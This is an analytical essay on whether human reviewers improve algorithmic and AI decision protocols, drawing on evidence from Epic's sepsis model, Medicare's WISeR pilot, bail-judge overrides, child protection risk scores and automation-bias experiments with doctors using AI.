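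According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, and cited a study linking its system to lower mortality. The threshold argument is weak because Michigan's threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight, and raising it would have made the model miss even more cases.

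Nobody knows how many patients the model harmed. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but doctors recognised many of the cases it missed without an alert. A reviewer at the bedside probably could not have discovered the problem. A doctor would notice that most alerts were false, but that is also true of useful screening tools, and a few dozen patients are too few to estimate a 67% miss rate. Discovering the problem required comparing the scores with the outcomes of thousands of local patients, ideally before switching on the alerts.

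These results are now mostly out of date, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. In 2022 Epic released a second version, a different type of model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition.

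Three studies tested the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had adjusted the model to their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston.

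| Study | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The studies used different thresholds and definitions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the four-system study also ran the original model on the same patients, and the new version performed better everywhere, so Epic seems to have fixed a good deal.

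Most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. The table also somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it counts each patient once, while clinicians see a stream of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so neither threshold would have worked well at the other site. The study excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan instead of 60%.

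### WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It brings prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it is given, to a part of Medicare that had rarely used it. The pilot covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a private company uses AI to help compare doctors' requests with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Doctors can provide treatment without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the claim before payment.

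The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says that a person makes every denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to confirm that a request fails the coverage rules before the company denies it. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The head of Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, likewise says in HFMA, a publication on healthcare finance, that the software denies nothing and only passes on requests it cannot clear, which would mean that it acts alone only when it approves a request.

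The reviewers are not independent, however. CMS's *WISeR provider fact sheet* says that they work for the companies, and that the companies can earn a share of the money that refusals save. To limit the incentive to refuse, CMS pays nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, pays at most once per patient for a given service, audits decisions, and cuts payments when they are inaccurate. But if nobody contests a wrong refusal, the company keeps its fee unless an audit catches the error.

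Patients and doctors describe a difficult start to WISeR, Medicare's AI pilot. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has regular injections for back pain, said he had to make a second trip for one injection, spending ten hours on the road in total. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards, said the pilot had refused one component of his treatment, which effectively blocked the whole procedure. An executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks, against a target of 72 hours, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the pilot. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, said in a statement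 that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

These accounts are good evidence of delay and confusion, but they don't show that the AI misjudged anyone. A clinician may have made the decision about Magnuson without much influence from the software, or the coverage rules may have excluded the treatment. The newsletter also reports that federal and company officials estimate 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. The rest could include unnecessary treatments, missing paperwork and mistakes, in unknown proportions.

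HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes the latest analysis of how much care people received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who published the analysis in October, compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June, visits fell by 15.0% for spinal steroid injections and 19.5% for the other services, relative to the trend in the other states. If the reported monthly changes are averages per state, the total was about 6,000 fewer visits in the hospitals and clinics studied. Neprash said the key question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and that the data cannot yet show which.

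CMS has found problems too. It demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies within three months because of slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The demands appear in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

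The company's clinician is the first person who could catch a wrong refusal, but only if they read the medical record and don't just confirm what the software flagged. The patient's own doctor could point out the mistake when resubmitting the request, and a CMS auditor could find it later still, but by then a patient like Magnuson may have spent months in pain.

### No check, a nominal check, or no local validation

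In Robodebt and MiDAS, officials mostly did not examine cases before the institution acted. These two systems give the strongest support to the claim that protocols need human assessment, because ordinary facts about individuals exposed the errors, such as when a person worked or whether they had lied. An official who could obtain those facts and had permission to drop the case would have prevented a lot of harm.

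A human check is nominal if a person must approve each output but lacks the time, information or freedom to reject it. Adding a second signature to such a check would not help. WISeR's critics suspect, but have not shown, that its human review is nominal. TechTarget reports their argument that busy clinicians will tend to defer to the AI. CMS could test this by giving a random sample of refused requests to independent doctors who don't know the outcome and counting how many they would have approved.

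Doctors with real authority reviewed the alerts from Epic's original model, but the company had developed it on data from three other organisations, and it performed poorly at Michigan. Requiring a doctor to look at each alert did not help in the 1,709 cases that triggered no alert. Testing the model on local patients would have revealed the problem. Similarly, comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with actual payslips would have been enough to expose the problem with Robodebt.

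### What these cases cannot show

These four cases provide almost no evidence of how often protocols fail, because inquiries, lawsuits and news reports mostly concern failures. Even Epic's original model has had some success. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, announced that in a peer-reviewed randomised trial, patients received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when emergency staff could see the model's warnings than under usual care. Alerts that are usually wrong may still help if checking them takes little effort and staff respond well.

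Known failures also tend to be the ones victims notice. Someone who receives a false debt notice can complain. A patient whose sepsis never triggered an alert will probably not find out that the alert was missing, and nobody complains about a payment that software wrongly approved.

The cases also don't show that officials working without a protocol would have done better. To judge that for MiDAS, we would need to know how often Michigan's staff wrongly alleged fraud when they decided similar cases by hand. We can't infer that rate from the later re-reviews, because the staff who did them knew the system had been discredited and had far more reason to doubt each accusation than an official handling routine cases.

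## Do experts judge individual cases better than a formula?

Nobody knows whether Michigan's staff would have judged fraud better by hand. In other fields, researchers have compared experts with formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the experts have usually been equally or less accurate. These results are the most serious objection to requiring human assessment of every output.

### Seventy years of comparisons

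In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did. The studies compared two ways of turning facts into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them the clinical method, in which a person thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and the mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The mechanical method can also use human impressions, such as an interviewer's rating of a patient entered as a number in the equation.

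Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in the preface to a later edition of his book that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). On these figures, roughly half the studies or more were close to a tie. Even a tie weakens the case for mandatory review, because a formula usually costs much less per case than an expert.

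A 2006 meta-analysis that covered only mental health practitioners reached a similar result. Across 92 comparisons from 67 studies, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available.

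### Why formulas do well

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but an expert may weigh them differently on a busy afternoon or after a bad experience with a similar case. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise", and it reduces accuracy even if the expert weighs the facts correctly on average.

Suppose an expert's estimate equals the formula's score plus a random error. Correlation measures how closely predictions follow outcomes, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The expert's correlation is then:

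r(expert) = r(formula) × √(V / (V + N))

Here *V* is the variance of the formula's scores across cases and *N* is the variance of the expert's random error. If the formula's correlation is 0.40 and *N* is half of *V*, the expert's correlation is 0.40 × √(1/1.5), or about 0.33, so the expert predicts worse than the formula despite knowing everything in it.

The comparisons leave out much of what experts do, however. The two methods Grove and Meehl compare both start from a given set of facts, whereas an expert might notice that an important fact is missing and find it. People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. The comparisons also test the expert against the formula, while a reviewer normally sees the formula's answer and only decides when to depart from it. An expert who would be less accurate than the formula over 1,000 cases could still improve on its results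 by choosing the right 20 to change.

### When an override helps

Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An expert overrides it in 100 of the 1,000, including 40 that the formula got wrong.

| | Formula right | Formula wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert overrides | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Expert accepts | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The expert fixes 40 decisions and breaks 60. That leaves 740 + 40 = 780 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

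This expert does have some skill at finding the formula's errors. The formula was wrong in 40% of the cases they overrode, compared with 20% of all cases, which is twice the rate expected from choosing cases at random. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

An expert needs stronger evidence to override a more accurate formula. The odds that an 80% accurate formula is wrong about a given case are 1 to 4. To make those odds even, the expert needs evidence four times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct answers. If the formula is 95% accurate, the evidence has to be 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but few facts in an ordinary file would.

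If dismissing a true case is *c* times as bad as keeping a false alarm, a reviewer should dismiss a flag only when the chance that it is false exceeds *c* / (*c* + 1). The reviewer of the screening protocol's 670 flags dismissed 410, of which 392 (96%) were false alarms and 18 were true cases. Those dismissals do more good than harm unless dismissing a true case is more than about 22 times as bad as keeping a false alarm (392 / 18).

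### Bail judges

Bail judges often see a formula's recommendation and can reject it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation could improve on it.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there gives bail judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

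A judge might override the algorithm only because they are more lenient than its designers, so an override alone doesn't show how well the judge predicts. To isolate skill at prediction, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

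Any such comparison faces the selective-labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for the people whom someone chose to release, admit or leave untreated. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have misbehaved. Researchers might fill the gap using released defendants with the same risk score, but those defendants may differ from the jailed ones. If judges jail people because they know about threats that the score leaves out, the released defendants will be safer than the jailed ones, and the algorithm will look better than it is. The algorithm will look worse than it is if judges mistakenly jail the less dangerous people. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed that all the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, and then that none would, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0%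 to 98%.

The researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases nearly show how all such defendants behave if released. The researchers compared misconduct with release rates across judges, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score. The main figures therefore depend on extrapolation, though several methods of extrapolating gave similar results.

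The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar-looking cases. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second model that predicted judges' own release decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the ones the model predicted for them, so they were probably adding useful information. The worse judges did less well than their predicted decisions would have, which suggests that they were adding noise.

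Some of that noise had identifiable sources. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

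Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with more than three years of data. Experts with more time might also do better than these judges did. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little opportunity to learn anything new about the defendant.

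Research in other fields also gives reasons to doubt overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. That may be because doctors know when the guidelines don't apply, although they can also be wrong about their own health.

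### Child protection workers

Child protection workers often know what the caller has just reported, an important fact that their scoring tool leaves out. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined hotline workers who received some erroneous risk scores. As Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. So they could tell some bad scores from good ones, but the expert in the override table could do that too and still lowered accuracy.

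Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used a randomised trial in a Colorado county to measure what happened to the children. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

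The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation, so workers who followed it blindly could break the law. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record, and they were not supposed to investigate an allegation that did not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child's score was high.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which avoid much of the selective-labels problem because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. When teams had access to the score, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child (p = 0.068). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no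 effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, which the first result barely meets and the second narrowly misses.

There are other reasons for caution. Grimon and Mills chose the outcomes in the index before the trial but did not specify then how to combine them. In an August 2025 version of the paper, they had put the fall in injury admissions at 29%. They also found no clear effect on later reports of maltreatment or on removals into foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

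When the score was available, the teams investigated more of the children who turned out to be at risk of harm but, oddly, not more families overall or more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation. The team notes fit this explanation, as they contained more discussion of recent changes in the family's circumstances when teams had the score.

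In the trial, workers did better with a score than without one. The trial did not directly compare them with the algorithm alone, because letting the algorithm decide by itself would not have been legally or practically feasible. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone, but this estimate requires assumptions that the main result does not.

Workers elsewhere have used similar scores differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western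 United States where the software could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so this modest result does not come from an opponent of such tools.

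Overrides can change both the number of errors and who bears them. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 20% under the algorithm alone, and workers' judgment cut it to 9%. They also cite Alex Albright's study of a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, but the Kentucky result is hard to defend on any grounds.

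### College admissions officers

Lee and colleagues tested whether experts would stop an arbitrary choice of model from affecting people's lives. They built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, using the same method but slightly different historical data. The models were similarly accurate overall, but they gave 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

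Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21), which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval rules out effects much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

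The experiment is decent evidence that the officers did not mechanically follow the score, though officers who ignored it entirely would have produced the same result. It is not evidence that they picked better students, because the models predicted the university's own admission decisions, and a university weighs so many aims that there may be no single right answer to compare those decisions with.

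The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. An explicit recommendation may be harder to ignore. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges who follow a recommendation expect less blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

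### When discretion adds information

As in the broken-leg example, the Colorado teams knew about something the score did not include. This was the new allegation, which often mattered more than the family's history. The bail judges had less extra information, and most of them used it badly. Access to extra facts is not enough to make experts better than a formula, since the worst judges in that city saw the same kind of report as the best ones.

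Feedback could teach experts which facts to trust, but selective labels also limit what judges can learn from it. A judge may read in the newspaper about a released defendant who turned out to be dangerous, but never finds out that a jailed defendant was harmless. Judges who learn from these outcomes will tend to become more cautious, whether or not they should. This might help explain why the better judges had no more experience than the worse ones. None of these studies tested feedback directly, but a court could test it by regularly telling a random half of its judges how the defendants they released had behaved, including the many who caused no trouble.

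Experts also do better when they override the formula only in rare cases. Suppose the expert who overrode 100 cases had changed only the 20 with the strongest evidence, and the formula was wrong in 16 of them. Accuracy would have risen from 80% to 81.2% instead of falling to 78%. The gain is small, and it depends on the expert being able to tell strong evidence from weak.

If the same kind of exception keeps coming up, the institution may do better to add it to the formula. A bail court could record whether defendants have stable housing or are receiving treatment for addiction, and check whether those facts predict misconduct. If they do, the formula can include them for every defendant, even those whose judge would not have thought to ask.

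## Do human reviewers catch a protocol's errors?

The bail judges caused most of their harm by rejecting sound recommendations. Reviewers can also accept unsound ones, a mistake researchers have studied mainly in medicine, by showing doctors advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two tests of successful review. Review passes what we can call the added-value test if the person and protocol together do better than the protocol alone. It passes the no-harm test if they do at least as well as the person alone.

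The right test depends on what the institution would otherwise do. An insurer whose software could settle claims by itself needs to know whether its reviewers improve on the software's decisions, which is the added-value test. A hospital whose radiologists would otherwise read every scan unaided needs to know at least that the software doesn't make their readings worse, which is the no-harm test. If a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, a protocol is right 90% of the time alone, and the doctor using the protocol is right 80% of the time, the combination passes the no-harm test because it is more accurate than the doctor alone. It fails the added-value test because it is less accurate than the protocol alone.

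### A protocol that deteriorated

Schlicker and colleagues gave 48 participants a protocol that got steadily worse. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of recommendations. The researchers had set these by hand but told participants they came from an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation.

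The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. At the start they failed the added-value test, because the recommendations alone were 90% accurate. After that they were more accurate than the recommendations but less accurate than unaided participants, so they failed the no-harm test. The unaided figures come from half of the participants, who had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the 40 recordings, so harder sounds don't explain the decline.

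Anyone who had worked out what was happening in the last ten could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. But only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Some of this is understandable, because the trials did not reveal the right answers and participants could judge the system only by how often they disagreed with it. Someone who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's, would on average disagree with it about three times in ten when it is 90% accurate, four or five times when it is 60% accurate, and five times when it is 50% accurate. Most people would attribute that increase to chance. But when the system is always wrong, the same person would disagree with it seven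 or eight times in ten, and most participants did not report noticing even that.

### Planted errors

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half saw the original suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

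Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave average scores of 84.9% to physicians shown the original suggestions and 73.3% to those shown the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some physicians who never looked at its advice.

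No group worked without ChatGPT, so we can't apply the no-harm test. The physicians may well have passed the added-value test. They named the right leading diagnosis in 76% of cases with the flawed suggestions. If every planted error made the leading diagnosis wrong, the suggestions themselves could have been right in at most half. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

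An earlier experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns below give the results from Sánchez's review. The last column is their average, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions in those 40 cases.

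| Readers | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so on these figures only the very experienced readers passed the added-value test, and they passed narrowly. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the best group accepted or otherwise misjudged more than half of those cases.

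A protocol can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose study Sánchez also reviews, had ten NHS breast-screening readers interpret 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers clearly failed the no-harm test on those cases. However, the AI can't help readers find a cancer it has missed, so looking only at those cases leaves out any benefit it has on others.

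The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in a working screening programme to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two people. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. AI-supported reading therefore passes the no-harm test against ordinary practice. The trial does not settle the added-value test because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

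### Better than unaided, worse than the AI

Researchers have also given doctors a language model's ordinary output, including any mistakes. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a random half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for complex written cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a customised version that compared its assessment with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested a newer model, GPT-5, on kidney disease. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts in support.

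| Task and AI system | Doctors unaided by AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex general cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Complex general cases, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% |
| Skin disease, CORA | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

The scoring differs between rows, so comparisons are meaningful mainly within a row. In every row, doctors with AI scored at least as well as unaided doctors but below the AI alone. The first result is the weakest, since the confidence interval for GPT-4's effect on doctors runs from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. In the second row, the difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it could easily be due to chance.

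The skin-disease study shows where the pair lost ground to the AI. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answer and its citations and could change their mind. The published counts give this table of the 736 first answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

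Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right. They also abandoned six correct answers that CORA shared. That left them with 608 correct answers, compared with 521 unaided and 644 if they had copied CORA every time:

644 − 61 + 31 − 6 = 608

These physicians rejected a correct answer from CORA and stayed wrong 61 times, about twice the number of CORA's errors that they resisted. On balance, they trusted CORA too little.

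The physicians also accepted CORA's wrong answers more often when a citation seemed to support them. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer. Among the 48 cases where only the physician was right, physicians resisted CORA in 23 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supportive citations. The cases with convincing citations may have been harder, or physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the citations generously. Still, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer is worrying, since citations are meant to help doctors check.

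Radiologists can also underuse AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but giving them its output did not improve their average performance. The team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

### Pooling the experiments

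In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 74 studies of people working with AI, covering experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They compared each human-AI pair with whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. On average, the pairs did worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

This comparison is the same as the added-value test when the AI is better than the human. When the human is better, it is stricter than the no-harm test, because the pair has to beat the human and not just match them. The pairs generally failed when the AI was better, as in the table of language-model studies. They tended to succeed when the human was better, so a weaker AI can still be useful to someone who knows when to ignore it.

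That makes the heart-sound experiment look unusual. In its later stages, the participants performed better than the AI, but the AI's recommendations still made their performance worse. This was probably because they had started with a good system, had been told it was 96% accurate, and weren't told when that stopped being true.

In healthcare, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. On this evidence, an institution that adds a good protocol to its experts' work can often expect better decisions. If the protocol already outperforms the experts, however, the institution should expect adding them to make decisions slightly worse, unless it has reason to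 think its reviewers are exceptions.

### Anchoring and judging first

A reviewer could accept a wrong output for several reasons, including anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees shapes how they interpret the evidence. Taib and colleagues tracked the mammogram readers' eyes and found that incorrect prompts changed where they looked, while correct prompts did not.

Making reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the output did not improve their accuracy in two studies that randomised the order, though it should have if anchoring were the main problem. Schlicker and colleagues predicted an improvement, but in the last ten recordings the participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%,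 a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). All of the physicians in the skin-disease study judged first, and they still gave up 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

When the doctor judges first, the doctor's answer can also bias the AI's second opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, which was in the same message, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis. A hospital could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

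Wrong advice from people has a similar effect. Sánchez describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in recognising bad advice.

### Rare errors

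Checking also gets harder to sustain as a protocol improves. Suppose a protocol is wrong in one case in 200 and a reviewer sees 40 cases a day. The reviewer has about one error to find each working week, and carefully checking the other 199 cases changes nothing. Schlicker and colleagues note that detecting malfunctions takes sustained vigilance, especially when a system has previously performed flawlessly.

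Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how well reviewers catch rare errors. The recommendations were wrong for half of the heart-sound recordings, and one group in the ChatGPT trial received wrong suggestions in half of its cases. Reviewers who see an error every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than those who see one a week.

### Doubting one's own judgment

Reviewers may notice that an output looks wrong but conclude that the mistake is their own. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first became less confident in their initial classifications as the system got worse, even though those classifications were no less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI, though they describe this finding as exploratory.

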